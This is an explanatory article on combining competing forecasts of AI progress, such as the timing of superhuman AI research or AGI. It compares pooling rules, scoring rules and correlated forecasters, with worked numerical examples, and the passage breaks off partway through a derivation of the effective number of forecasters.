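# Combining Competing Forecasts of AI Progress When Forecasters Share Errors and the Event Happens Once

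## What does it mean to combine forecasts of AI progress?

Combining forecasts means turning several predictions about one question into a single prediction. A pooling rule is a formula for doing this, and the most familiar one is the plain average. A forecaster is any source of a forecast, whether a person, a team or a model. Statisticians and economists have worked on combining forecasts for decades, mostly for quantities that recur, such as rainfall or inflation, where each forecaster builds up a record.

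Organisations that plan around artificial intelligence face a harder version of the problem. A ministry or company may want to know when AI systems will do research or office work without people, because the date affects hiring, security spending and legislation. Its advisers often disagree by years or decades, and several may have drawn on the same few measurements. The event will also happen at most once, so nobody can check how often each adviser has been right about it before.

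Before any of that matters, the forecasts have to concern the same event. With AI they frequently do not.

### The disagreement in late 2026

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", or SAR, will likely arrive during 2027. They define SAR roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines on the team, had put only 50% on SAR arriving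 before 2029.

A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records on short-range questions) expects much slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If this happens at all, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters give 2047. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

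Somebody copying the number into a briefing can easily drop the phrase "if this happens at all". Multiplying an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 by a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives at all, gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The same method gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and the chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

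Sceptics of rapid self-improvement often make a different kind of forecast. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam asked whether AI systems that improve their own successors would set off a runaway acceleration. He estimated that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself, but allowed that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His claim is about what happens once AI does the research, and it includes no date or probability. A reader could accept it in full and still expect SAR in 2027, with diminishing returns then preventing runaway progress. The claim therefore can't be averaged with other forecasts, although the argument may well change a forecaster's answer to a separate question that does have a date.

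SAR and the panel's AGI are also different events. SAR concerns one kind of work inside AI companies, while the panel's definition of AGI covers every desk job, includes a price condition, and requires most experts to agree that AGI has arrived. Someone could consistently expect SAR in 2027 and AGI in the 2040s. Averaging 2027 and 2050 gives mid-2038, which is not a forecast of either event.

The two groups appear to disagree about more than definitions. AI that automates all white-collar work is fairly close to the panel's AGI, yet the forecasts differ widely: one group gives a 35–65% chance before 2028, and the other gives about 20% by 2039. Some of the gap may come from the cost ceiling, the requirement that panellists agree, and the assumption of no slowdown. Some may also come from the panel having answered six months earlier. These factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

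By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree about the same event, so it makes sense to pool their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", which is not very far from the AI Futures Project's forecast.

The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the forecasters stay the same. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, describes a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. They gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance that machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people, but only a 20% chance that all occupations would be open to automation by 2079. The reviewer could not see why the answers should differ so much, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

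Definitions also change over time. The AI Futures Project's 2025 *Takeoff Forecast* defines SAR as an AI that matches the best human researcher in the field, works faster, and costs little enough for a company to run many copies at once. The 2026 definition depends on which of two workforces a company would prefer. An organisation that labels both "SAR" and averages the old forecast with the new one may be combining forecasts of two different events without noticing.

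### An organisation with four forecasts

Suppose an organisation asks four forecasters whether AI will carry out all frontier AI research without human researchers by the end of 2028. Forecaster A says 60%, B says 50%, C says 40% and D says 5%.

The question resembles SAR, but it concerns what companies do, while SAR describes what a company would prefer if it had to choose. A company might have a system that meets the SAR definition and still keep its human researchers, for safety or because a law requires it.

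The four answers also have to assume the same conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 70% probability if nobody slows AI development and 10% if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The unconditional probability is then 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.55. Two forecasters with identical views could therefore report 70% and 55% if only one of them assumes no slowdown. To avoid this, the organisation has asked A, B, C and D for unconditional probabilities, which include the chance of a slowdown.

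A, B and C all extrapolate the same measurements of task length from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR uses tasks, mostly in software, for which it knows how long skilled people take, and estimates the task length at which a given AI system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. That length has grown roughly exponentially. The three forecasters' answers range from 40% to 60% because they fit different curves to this growth and choose different task lengths as the point at which human researchers become unnecessary.

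D starts from evidence about the use of AI inside companies, of the kind reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run and serve models. D sees that the agents fail most half-day tasks and concludes that the last human researcher will not leave by 2028. Another forecaster might see that the success rates at least doubled in seven months and give a higher probability. There is dispute over whether task-length charts or company records are the better guide. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that the charts badly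 mislead.

The twenty-point disagreement between A, B and C is weak evidence that they think independently. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives three personal forecasts of when there will be an "Automated Coder", a system that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The three forecasters shared a model and much of their evidence, and each assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their median dates were still November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, and the dates by which they were 90% confident ran from 2030 to 2070. Forecasters can disagree widely about what the same data imply and still all be wrong together if the data are misleading.

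### How to score a forecast

To say that one forecast was better than another requires a measure of error, or loss. Two are standard for yes-or-no events.

Log loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. D gave a 5% probability to AI carrying out all frontier research by the end of 2028. If that happens, D's log loss will be −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats.

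Squared loss, also called the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the same case, D's squared loss is (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025.

The same arithmetic for all four forecasters gives:

| Forecaster | Probability | Log loss if it happens | Log loss if it does not | Squared loss if it happens | Squared loss if it does not |
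|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| B | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 40% | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| D | 5% | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

Under both measures, a forecaster does best on average by reporting what he or she believes. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. The expected squared loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A similar calculation gives the same result for log loss.

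Squared loss and log loss treat extreme forecasts differently. If D had said 0.1% instead of 5% and the event then happened, D's squared loss would rise only from 0.90 to just under 1, its maximum. D's log loss would rise from 3.0 to 6.9 nats. Log loss has no maximum, and a forecaster who says 0% receives an infinite loss if the event happens. An organisation that most fears dismissing something that then happens has reason to prefer log loss.

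Regret is the combined forecast's total loss minus the total loss of the forecaster who did best in hindsight. The plain average of the four forecasts is 38.75%. If the event happens, the average has a log loss of 0.95 nats and A, the best forecaster, has 0.51, so the regret is 0.44. If it does not happen, D is the best forecaster with a loss of 0.05, and the average has 0.49, so the regret is again 0.44.

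A combined forecast can have low regret and still be inaccurate. If all four forecasters had said 5% and the event then happened, the combined forecast would also have been 5%, with a loss of 3.00 nats and zero regret. Regret measures how much the organisation lost by not knowing which forecaster to trust, so it doesn't include errors that all the forecasters share.

### Three difficulties that people run together

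Combining forecasts of AI progress raises several distinct problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. People who discuss these forecasts often conflate the problems when they say that "everything is correlated" and that "we only get one try".

Correlated forecasters are forecasters whose errors move together because they share data, methods or readings. If METR's task lengths overstate what AI can do in real research, then A, B and C are all too high at once, and the organisation has something closer to one and a half opinions in favour of an early date than to three. (The exact figure depends on how strongly their errors are related, which the organisation does not know.)

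In one real case, four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, before METR published a report on 5 November 2026 (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in previous years, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues call the report the biggest source of their revised forecast, and Mowshowitz describes many others who reconsidered their timelines in response, including the OpenAI board member Paul Christiano. An organisation that counted these revisions as separate confirmations would count one report several times. It also could not easily check the report, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

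People who doubt that progress will be fast can share evidence too. Smith recounts in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) that the writer Theo Jaffee supported Naam's sceptical case by pointing to OpenAI's data, which Naam had also used. If the organisation hired a fifth forecaster who also worked from those figures, the new forecaster would support D but might add very little information.

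Correlated outcomes are a property of the questions, and arise when the answers to several questions depend on a common cause, such as the overall pace of AI progress. Suppose the organisation tests its forecasters on ten questions that resolve in 2027, on topics such as benchmark scores, revenue and agents' success rates. Most of the answers will probably favour A if progress is fast and D if it is slow, so ten correct answers may reflect only one correct guess about the pace.

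Either kind of correlation can occur without the other. Four forecasters with entirely separate evidence would still face correlated outcomes if every test question were about AI in 2027. Three forecasters who all copied one newsletter would make correlated errors even on unrelated questions, such as who wins a football match and how large a wheat harvest is.

The last difficulty is that the event happens once. Suppose the organisation begins with equal trust in A and D. If AI takes over frontier research by the end of 2028, the organisation should favour A by 12 to 1, because A gave this a 60% chance and D gave it 5%. If AI does not, the organisation should favour D by about 2.4 to 1, the ratio of 95% to 40%. The second result is weak evidence, and either result would come after the organisation has had to act. This difficulty would remain even if the forecasters were independent. Many of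 the best-known guarantees in learning from expert advice concern total loss over many rounds, but here there is only one.

### One belief or one plan

An organisation with four forecasts may want a single probability to publish or feed into a model, or it may want to use the forecasts to decide what to do.

The second task sometimes needs much less agreement than the first. Suppose a precaution would fully prevent some loss and costs a fiftieth of that loss. On expected cost alone, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the event exceeds 2%. All four forecasts, including D's, are above that threshold, so the organisation can act without settling who is right. If the precaution costs a fifth of the loss, the threshold is 20%, and only D's forecast falls below it. The plain average of 38.75% is still above the threshold, but that result depends on how much weight three forecasters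 with the same data deserve.

Planning also allows choices that have no equivalent in a probability, such as gaining time, keeping two options open, or taking a small step now and a larger one later. Mowshowitz objects equally to plans that assume the crucial events will come after 2027 and to plans that assume they will come in 2027 and have no fallback if they come later. A planner can accept both objections without deciding whether the chance is 5% or 60%. But the planner does need to know how badly each plan would turn out under each outcome, and nobody asked the four forecasters about that.

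## Which rules turn several forecasts into one, and how much does the choice matter?

Combining the forecasts of A, B, C and D into one probability can give anything from about 15% to 45%, depending on the pooling rule. Each common rule is right under some assumption about why forecasters disagree, and can mislead badly when that assumption fails. The calculations below give all four forecasters equal weight. The next section covers whether A, B and C deserve equal weight, given that they share their data.

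### Averaging probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities, *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. With equal weights, the four forecasts give 38.75%.

The laws of probability require the simple average if the organisation believes that one of the four has the right model and has no idea which. Each forecast then has a 25% chance of being the right answer, so the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.3875. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the rule with a smaller example, in which one expert gives an event 1%, another gives it 10%, and the listener cannot tell which to trust. The essay argues for averaging the probabilities, which gives 5.5%, rather than the log odds, which gives 3.2%.

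The main weakness of the linear pool is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are less decisive than the evidence allows.

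Averaging forecasts does not combine the evidence behind them, so the average can be too close to 50% even when each forecast is calibrated. Suppose that rain depends on wind and air pressure, which are unrelated, and that each favours rain on half of all days. It rains on 90% of days when both favour it, 50% when only one does, and 10% when neither does. One forecaster sees only the wind, and correctly gives a 70% chance of rain when the wind favours it and 30% when it does not. Another does the same with the pressure. When both say 70%, their average is 70%, but it rains on 90% of those days. When both say 30%, their average is 30%, but it rains on only 10%.

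A short calculation shows that the weather is not special. Let *p* and *q* be two calibrated forecasts, *y* the outcome (0 or 1) and *m* their plain average. Because *p* is calibrated, its covariance with *y*, a measure of how far the two move together, equals its own variance. The same is true of *q*. It follows that

Cov(*m*, *y*) − Var(*m*) = Var(*p* − *q*) / 4.

The right-hand side is positive unless the two forecasts always differ by the same amount. When it is positive, the best-fitting line for predicting the outcome from the average has a slope, Cov(*m*, *y*)/Var(*m*), greater than 1. When the average rises by ten percentage points, the event's frequency rises by more than ten. In the rain example, the slope is 2.

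According to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, the linear pool tends to become more underconfident as the forecasters' central estimates spread out. This matters less if the individual forecasters are overconfident, because the caution that averaging adds can offset their overconfidence. Nobody knows whether A, B, C and D are calibrated about the end of human AI research, since none of them has forecast it before.

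### Averaging on the scale of odds

The logarithmic pool works with odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 60% becomes 1.5 and 5% becomes 0.053. It averages their logarithms:

ln *o* = *w*₁ ln *o*₁ + *w*₂ ln *o*₂ + … + *w*ₙ ln *o*ₙ.

With four equally weighted forecasters, the geometric mean of the odds is the fourth root of their product. The odds are 1.5, 1, 0.667 and 0.053. Their product is 0.053, the fourth root of that is 0.479, and the pooled probability is 0.479/1.479, or 32.4%. If a question has more than two possible answers, the rule is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each answer and rescale the results to sum to one.

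An advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all four forecasters think a new report was twice as likely to appear if the event is coming by 2028 as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each of them should double their odds. The organisation could pool the four updated forecasts, or it could double the odds of its old pooled forecast. The logarithmic pool gives 48.9% either way. The linear pool gives 52.1% if the organisation pools the updated forecasts and 55.9% if it updates the old pooled forecast.

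The main weakness of the logarithmic pool is that one forecaster can override all the others. If D said 0%, D's odds would be zero, so the product and the pooled probability would also be zero, whatever A, B and C thought. Likewise, a single forecast of 100% would make the pooled probability 100%, and if one forecaster said 0% while another said 100%, the formula would be undefined. Forecasts close to 0% also have a large effect. If D moved from 5% to 0.1%, the logarithmic pool would fall from 32.4% to 15.1%, while the linear pool would fall only from 38.75% to 37.5%.

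Whether that sensitivity is a fault depends on what D knows. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, uses the same forecasts of 1% and 10% as the essay above, but to make a point in favour of odds. If the lower forecast drops from 1% to 0.1%, the linear pool falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. He finds this sensitivity attractive in theory, but advisable only if people who give extreme probabilities mean them and are not just overconfident. It is hard to imagine what evidence would justify a forecast of 0.1% rather than 1% for AI in 2028.

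The logarithmic pool also depends on how finely the organisation divides a question. Suppose one forecaster gives the event a 50% chance in 2027, 10% in 2028 and 40% later or never, and another gives 10%, 50% and 40%. Both give 60% by the end of 2028. Logarithmically pooling these two 60% forecasts gives 60%, but pooling the three-way forecasts and then adding 2027 and 2028 gives 52.8%. The linear pool gives 60% either way, which makes it more practical for anyone who wants a forecast for every year.

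### Taking the middle

The median is the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of forecasts is even. Here the middle two are B's 50% and C's 40%, so the median is 45%.

The median protects against a single wild forecast, because D could say anything from 0% to 40% without changing it. But D is the only forecaster who does not extrapolate METR's task lengths, and the median discards nearly everything D contributes. A majority relying on the same data can always outvote a minority with different evidence. Trimming drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. With four forecasts, it removes A and D and again gives 45%.

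The evidence favours simple rules for combining forecasts but doesn't settle which is best. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and concludes that equal-weight averages are hard to beat, even with elaborate weighting schemes that should do better in theory. In the M4 forecasting competition, a plain average came third for yearly series, and a median of four simple methods came sixth overall for single-number forecasts. The review finds little consensus on whether the mean or the median is better. One study found no significant difference, another supported the mean, and two recommended the median. Most of this research concerns single-number forecasts of quantities that recur, such as economic growth. The review adds that combining forecasts brings little benefit when they rest on the same or highly overlapping information.

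### Pushing the result away from 50%

Extremizing moves a pooled probability away from 50%. The usual formula raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1. With *a* = 1.5, the linear pool falls from 38.75% to 33.5%, and the logarithmic pool from 32.4% to 24.9%.

Extremizing can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each receives a separate piece of evidence that favours the event by 1.5 to 1. Each now says 60%. Somebody who had seen both pieces would multiply 1.5 by 1.5, get odds of 2.25, and say 69%. Averaging the two forecasts by any method still gives 60%, but extremizing with *a* = 2 gives 69%. In the rain example, a power of about 2.6 turns the pooled 70% into the correct 90%. If the two forecasters had instead read the same report, 60% would already be right, and extremizing would count the report twice.

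Besides requiring a choice of *a*, extremizing has a less obvious weakness. It pushes forecasts away from 50%, which may be the wrong reference point. Suppose an event has a 10% chance before anyone sees evidence, and two forecasters with separate evidence each arrive at 30%. Each forecaster's evidence has multiplied the odds by 3.86. Somebody with both pieces of evidence would apply that factor twice and arrive at 62%. The usual formula with *a* = 2 instead lowers the 30% to 15.5%, because 30% is below 50%. There is no agreed starting probability for the end of human AI research by 2028, so an organisation that extremizes may not know which direction to push the forecast.

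Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is a more flexible version of the same idea. Their beta-transformed linear pool passes the average through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. If both equal 1, the average stays as it is, and if both equal 2, the organisation's 38.75% becomes 33.4%. Unequal values allow for a starting point other than 50%. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method to forecasts of a whole range of values. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) covers its use for the time until an event, which is the form AI timelines take. But the parameters have to be estimated from training data. Weather services can use thousands of past forecasts, while an organisation with four forecasts of one event would have to guess.

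### Pooling whole distributions of dates

Forecasters of AI often give a distribution over dates instead of one probability. The organisation can average these distributions vertically, by choosing a year and averaging the probabilities that the event will have happened by then. Or it can average them horizontally, by choosing a probability, such as 50%, and averaging the dates at which the forecasters reach it. The horizontal method is called quantile averaging because these dates are quantiles.

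Averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles can give very different results. Suppose one forecaster thinks the event equally likely at any time from 2027 to 2031, and another thinks it equally likely at any time from 2040 to 2060. Averaging probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2031, with the other 50% spread evenly from 2040 to 2060. Averaging quantiles means averaging the dates at which the two forecasters reach the same cumulative probability *u*. The first reaches it at 2027 + 4*u* and the second at 2040 + 20*u*, so the average is 2033.5 + 12*u*. That is a uniform distribution from mid-2033 to mid-2045, which leaves no chance of the event by 2031.

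Both pooled distributions have the same mean, 2039.5. Their standard deviations are 11.3 years for the averaged probabilities and 3.5 years for the averaged quantiles. This is an instance of a general result in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013), by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler: the means always agree, and quantile averaging always gives the narrower distribution. In this example, however, the narrower distribution puts 54% of its probability between mid-2033 and 2040, when both forecasters are certain that the event will not happen. (The logarithmic pool is no help. The two distributions don't overlap, so between 2031 and 2040 it would have to combine a 100% with a 0%.)

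A planner whose forecasters hold rival models of the world should average their probabilities, which is called the linear pool. If one forecaster believes that AI will soon speed up its own development and another believes that hardware and experiments will hold it back, one of them is wrong. The linear pool accounts for both possibilities and gives an even chance that the event happens by 2031. Averaging the quantiles would lead the planner to prepare for the late 2030s, which is too late if the first forecaster is right and too early if the second is.

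Quantile averaging makes more sense when forecasters agree on how the world works but differ because each has estimated some input with error. This is closer to the situation of A, B and C, who fit different curves to the same measurements. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler tested both methods on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and quantile averaging did better whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found much less favourable evidence. Across 49 studies of expert judgement, quantile averages were the most precise forecasts but had reduced statistical accuracy. A test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average was statistically accurate in 28 of the studies, and a test at the 0.1% level would reject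 it in 15.

Each of the organisation's four forecasts covers only one date, so the organisation has to assume a shape for each forecaster's full probability distribution before it can average quantiles. If each forecaster thinks the event has a constant chance per month until it happens, then A's 60% over two years implies an average wait of 2.2 years, B's 50% implies 2.9 years, C's 40% implies 3.9 years and D's 5% implies 39 years. Averaging the quantiles is then the same as averaging the waits. The result is twelve years, mostly because of D's long wait, which implies only a 15.4% chance of the event within two years.

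The following table compares the rules, and also shows what would happen if D became more extreme.

| Pooling rule | D says 5% | D says 0.1% | D says 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Linear pool | 38.75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 32.4% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized with *a* = 1.5 | 24.9% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Quantile average, constant monthly chance | 15.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

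Almost all of this variation is due to D. If the organisation had only A, B and C, the first four rules would all give exactly 50%, and quantile averaging would give 48.7%. With D included, the choice of rule can change a decision. The earlier precaution with a threshold of 20% is worth taking under every rule in the first column except quantile averaging. If D's forecast were 0.1%, the precaution would be worth taking only under the median and the linear pool.

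### How Epoch AI and AI Impacts pooled forecasts

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used two rules in its 2023 review of ten forecasts of transformative or general AI. Five were formal models, such as Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors", which uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power such a system would need. The other five were judgements by individuals and groups, including the forecasting team Samotsvety and users of the prediction platform Metaculus. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and each judgement by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated.

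Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool because they start from different assumptions, and each weight can represent the probability that a model's assumptions are true. This rule suits rival models, but it requires that one of them be right, and all five could be wrong. For the judgements, Epoch AI used the weighted geometric mean of odds, because people who have already considered everything they know offer information to combine rather than competing assumptions. The combined forecast from the models was a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089, compared with 57% and 2045 from the judgements.

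The difference between the two rules explains little of the 44-year gap. With the same weights, a linear pool of the published judgements gives probabilities of about 24% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 85% by 2100, while the logarithmic pool gave 25%, 57% and 88%. The rule would have mattered more if the five judgements had been further apart, or closer to 0% or 100%.

Epoch AI warned that its results for the models were sensitive to the staff's weights and even more so to the pooling method. Judging by its figures, though, the weights matter much more for the probability by 2050, while the method could matter more for the median date. For the 2050 probability, a linear pool of the models' rounded figures gives 29% and a logarithmic pool gives 24%. One staff member put 83% of the weight on bio anchors and another put 14%, and linear pools using their weights give 41% and 16%, respectively. Three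 of the five models have median dates beyond 2100, one of them beyond 3000, so averaging the medians would give 2102 at the earliest, and probably a date far later than the linear pool's 2089.

AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, has relied on the linear pool. Each respondent gave three points, for example the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The analysts fitted a smooth distribution to each respondent's points, then averaged the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski repeated the analysis with different choices at each step.

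Some of the alternatives failed outright. Respondents were asked in how many years there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers, so taking the mean of the years was useless. The geometric mean of odds failed because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer overrides all the less extreme ones. When asked about full automation of occupations within ten years, the median respondent said 0%.

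Adamczewski also tried winsorizing, which means replacing extreme answers with milder ones, before taking the geometric mean of odds. This removes the veto, but the result then depends heavily on the limit the analyst chooses. When he treated answers below about 10% as 10% and those above about 90% as 90%, the result roughly matched the linear pool. He considers this an extreme limit, since the survey asked people about 10% and 90% chances. The same limit would raise D's forecast from 5% to 10% and the organisation's logarithmic pool from 32.4% to 36.6%, which is most of the way to the linear pool.

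The table shows how much the main choices affected the survey's results. Adamczewski reports some effects in years and describes others only in words.

| Choice | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Asking about all tasks or all occupations | Median date of 2047 for tasks and 2110 or 2116 for occupations (Adamczewski gives both), a difference of 63 or 69 years |
| Asking for a year or for a probability (tasks) | The median respondent reaches 50% after 20 years if asked for a year, and after 40 years if asked for probabilities |
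| Averaging probabilities or taking their median | "High" numerical impact: the median starts later, ends earlier and gives a more concentrated distribution |
| Type of curve fitted to each response | "Minimal" |

Adamczewski's preferred version combines the task and occupation answers, takes the median, and uses more flexible curves. It reaches a probability of 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The first two dates are 17 and 26 years later than in the earlier result for tasks, and the third is 7 years earlier. He has very low confidence that the median improves on the linear pool. He chose it because the median of the probabilities and the median of the years give the same answer, so he did not have to decide between them.

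He thought there was probably a theorem to this effect but had not found one. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves it under certain conditions, and also shows that the median is better calibrated than the averaged probabilities if the experts are independent and well calibrated. Some condition is certainly necessary, because with two forecasters the median is just the average, and the pair of forecasts above, for 2027–2031 and 2040–2060, gives quite different results in the two directions. The difference hardly matters in a large survey.

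The median is a questionable choice for planning when opinion splits into camps. Adamczewski found two large clusters of respondents on the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, one near 0% and the other near 100%. A median falls in or near the larger cluster and can jump when a few people change their minds, while the linear pool shows roughly how large each camp is. He recommends publishing the spread of opinion next to the pooled curve, which partly addresses this problem. For example, his pooled forecast for 2048 is 20%, but the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60%.

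### How the AI Futures Project pooled its methods

When the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in August 2026, it combined different methods rather than different people. Its model requires an estimate of how much computing power and algorithmic progress it would take to reach an Automated Coder. The project estimated this from METR's task lengths, from the revenue of the leading AI company, and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Each author then weighted the three methods and combined the results in a weighted mixture, or linear pool.

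A simplified version of the uplift method shows what goes into one of these forecasts. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

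The linear pool is a sensible rule here for the same reason as in Epoch AI's case, since revenue might turn out to be a poor guide to coding ability while uplift is a good one. The three methods gave similar dates, so another rule would probably have changed little. Uplift got the most weight, mainly because the level of uplift an Automated Coder would bring is clearer than the task length or revenue that would go with it.

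The forecasters then adjusted their results by judgment. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods had agreed "independently", which is extremizing by intuition. That would be justified if the methods used separate evidence, but all three feed into the same model, and Kokotajlo chose his own inputs for each. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simplified uplift model's results before he set his own inputs. Halstead thought the model was too confident, partly because it might have missed some factors, so he lowered its probability by January 2030 from 70% to 60% and its probability by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

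Lifland and colleagues published a separate distribution for each of their three authors rather than pooling them. Taking the median of the authors' dates at the 10%, 50% and 90% points would have reproduced Halstead's forecast, which reaches 50% in January 2029 and 90% in January 2050. Averaging their quantiles would have given almost the same dates, December 2028 and May 2050. One reader commented that Kokotajlo and Lifland had not moved closer together over the years, and one of the authors agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Another reader preferred that forecasting groups keep a variety of views without pressure to conform. Separate forecasts are more useful than a merged one to an organisation that wants to do its own pooling.

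The choice of inputs can matter far more than the choice of combining rule. METR's February research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), reports that a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's earlier model could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter measures whether growth in task length is speeding up, and the note suggests that task length may be too poorly defined to pin it down. This is one reason the group looked for other methods.

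By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions from August had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. The estimate may be wrong, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If it is right, a better pooling rule would not have helped, because when every distribution gives an outcome less than 4%, so do the linear pool, the logarithmic pool, the median and the quantile average. Extremizing would lower the figure further.

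## What does shared evidence between forecasters change?

A, B and C all extrapolate METR's task lengths, so their forecasts carry less information than three forecasts based on separate research. The size of the loss depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. That correlation also affects how much weight each forecaster should get and whether the combined probability should lie between the individual forecasts.

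### How many independent forecasters is a group worth?

Suppose that *n* forecasters each estimate a number, such as the year in which AI takes over research. Their errors average zero and have the same variance, *s*². The correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the two forecasters always make the same error. The error of their average then has a variance made up of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

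[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = (*s*²/*n*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The average of *m* independent forecasters with the same accuracy would have an error variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

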